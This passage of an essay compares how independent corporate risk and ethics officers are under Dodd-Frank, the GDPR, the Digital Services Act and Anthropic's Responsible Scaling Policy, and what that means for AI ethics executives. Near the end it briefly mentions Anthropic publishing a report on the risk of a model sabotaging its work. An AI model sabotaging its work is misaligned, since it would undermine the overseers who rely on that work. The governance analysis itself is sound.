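A law can provide a better comparison because it forces companies to appoint an officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* describes one such law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American banking after the crisis. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee chaired by an independent director. Those with at least $50 billion also had to designate a chief risk officer. A bank with $49 billion probably has much the same attitudes as one with $51 billion, so if their risks diverged after the law took effect, the officer would be a more likely cause than in the earlier studies.

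Even this comparison would not settle the question for ethics executives, because it measures the effect of requiring the post. That effect may be much smaller than the effect of an officer whom the directors wanted. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can give that person a small budget and ignore the advice.

Together, the studies make it likely that rank and access to the board help, but they don't show how much. The result for diversity staff is the most convincing because it comes from decades of data on the same workplaces and uses an outcome that employers had to report anyway.

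### What the European rules protect

Companies can give an officer some of this independence in writing, and European law sometimes requires this. The table compares two posts the law requires with Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, a post the AI company created for itself.

| | Data protection officer | Head of compliance at a very large online platform | Anthropic's responsible scaling officer |
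|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 38 | Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Voluntary company policy |
| Who appoints | The organisation | The company | Not specified |
| Removal | Not for doing the job | Only with the management body's approval | Not specified |
| Reports to | Highest level of management | Management body | Not specified, but shares decisions with the board |
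| Power to stop a product | None | None | Approves development and release decisions, with the chief executive |

Article 38 also forbids the organisation from instructing its data protection officer on how to do the job, so a manager can't order the officer to find that a product is lawful. But the officer's tasks are to advise, monitor and deal with the regulator, and the company can go ahead if it disagrees with the advice. The officer's main leverage is that the regulator may later ask what the advice was, and can order a company to stop using people's data.

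The best-documented use of Article 38 concerns an officer's dismissal. In 2018 Leistritz, a German engineering company, gave its data protection officer notice less than six months after the appointment, saying it was outsourcing the work. German courts found the dismissal invalid because German law allows a company to dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may give officers this stronger protection as long as it doesn't undermine the regulation's aims.

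The case also shows how limited the European rule is without national law. A company that wants to remove an awkward officer will rarely admit that the officer's work is the reason. It is much easier to cite a reorganisation, which is how many ethics teams at technology companies have ended.

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a head of compliance who is a senior manager independent of the operational side of the business. The head of compliance may warn the management body directly about risks or breaches. The company must also give the compliance staff enough authority and resources to do their work, which includes making sure that the company identifies the risks its service poses, such as risks to children or elections, and takes reasonable steps against them.

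Requiring a management body to approve an officer's removal gives limited protection, because that body may be made up of the people who want the product launched. The federal privacy order on Meta gives stronger protection by leaving removal to independent directors.

There seems to be no public case of a head of compliance using the right to warn the management body, but such warnings would normally stay private. In the clearest case of a product stopping under the act, the pressure came from outside the company. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, threatened to suspend the rewards, saying TikTok should have assessed the risks before the launch. TikTok suspended them within days and in August promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently. If TikTok's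 head of compliance objected before the launch, the objection didn't prevent it.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's officer can apparently block a launch, which neither European officer can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from AI. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, checking major contracts against the policy, and making sure the work has enough resources.

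Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

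The 2025 review of AI developers' safety policies found it unclear whether this officer owned the risks or only gave advice. The current wording is clearer, since approval is more than advice, but it doesn't settle what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, though not a very secure one if the chief executive can dismiss the officer.

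The board has a larger role when Anthropic wants to justify a risky model mainly by arguing that it adds little to the danger competitors' models already create. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. An extra check is sensible here because a company in a hurry can nearly always point to a competitor.

Ownership may protect the officer better than the policy does. The website AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took the post under an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public offering, states that the seven co-founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the trust will elect a majority of the board. A co-founder with some of those votes is much harder to remove than an employee like the data protection officer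 at Leistritz. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the research under review. If the same person holds both posts, Anthropic has the problem that critics found in Mia Glaese's job at OpenAI, which covers both research and safety.

The most visible decision under the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against people seeking help with biological and chemical weapons, including filters that block some answers. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the officer made that decision. Users could notice the filters because they sometimes blocked harmless scientific questions too. The officer's influence on the decision is unknown, because the two made it together and the chief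 executive may have wanted the filters just as much.

Anthropic also kept a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the policy, attributes this to a separate judgement about hacking risks and not to the policy's requirements. On that account, the decision is not a stronger example of the officer using their power.

Changes to the policy have also left the officer with less to enforce. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and said it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", according to Firstpost. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would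 set the pace. The new version commits Anthropic to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though the company says it may still pause at other times.

The argument about competitors is serious, but it weakens the officer's position. In most situations, the officer can no longer point to a written rule, like a Google reviewer after the company dropped its pledge on weapons. The officer also helps write the rules, since the officer and the chief executive propose policy changes and the board approves them.

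Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the officer is one of the people who receive the reports. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This lets staff bypass the officer, and no ethics team at another company is known to have had a similar provision in writing. Anthropic's log of policy changes from 2024 lists several small breaches, including tests it finished three days late. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, though a company is more likely to voluntarily disclose a missed deadline than a dangerous release.

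### Applying this to AI ethics

A reporting line to the board is harder to justify for an ethics executive than for a bank's risk officer. If a bank takes too much risk, its shareholders lose money, so directors have a selfish reason to listen. They have much less reason to act for a borrower rejected by biased software, so a line to the board probably helps most with harms that could also damage the company.

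The diversity study depended on annual government reports, which let employers and regulators see whether the number of women managers had risen. AI has no equivalent, and ethics executives deal with many kinds of harm, from insulting answers to emotional dependence, that no single unit can measure. Where someone has defined a measure, as the Justice Department did for Meta's housing advertisements, an officer can point to a missed target instead of arguing about whether there is a problem.

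Bank research also suggests that limits set in advance are useful. Many bank boards now adopt a "risk appetite" statement, which sets out how much risk the bank is willing to take. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators intervened, found that banks adopting such practices performed significantly better. This is an association, and careful boards may be more likely to write such statements in the first place. Limits are also easier to apply to a bank's deals than to a problem such as a chatbot's excessive flattery.

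Written thresholds for AI help less when nobody can measure reliably whether a model has crossed them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough at AI research to trigger the policy's next set of requirements. The company admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed this threshold, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, although it had concluded that the policy did not require one. Nobody can check such assessments against a record of past AI catastrophes, the way a bank's risk officer can check a forecast against last year's losses.

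Pernell's warning about licensing probably carries over, because it depends on how colleagues react to an appointment, not on what the officer measures. A product manager who knows the company has an ethics office may assume the office will catch any problem, even though it may not have heard of the product. Facebook's researchers encountered a similar problem when each team thought misinformation was another team's job. The diversity study points to a remedy, which is to make product managers expect that someone will ask them to explain their decisions. An ethics executive can do that without a veto, as long as the questions come before the launch and the answers affect how the company judges the manager.

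The sustainability research gives ethics executives a more modest reason for hope. If sustainability officers are better at reducing bad conduct than at increasing good conduct, an ethics executive may be more useful for refusing a harmful sale than for making a product good for its users. Google's refusal to sell credit scoring and Microsoft's refusal to scan drivers' faces fit that pattern, although both companies chose which refusals to describe.
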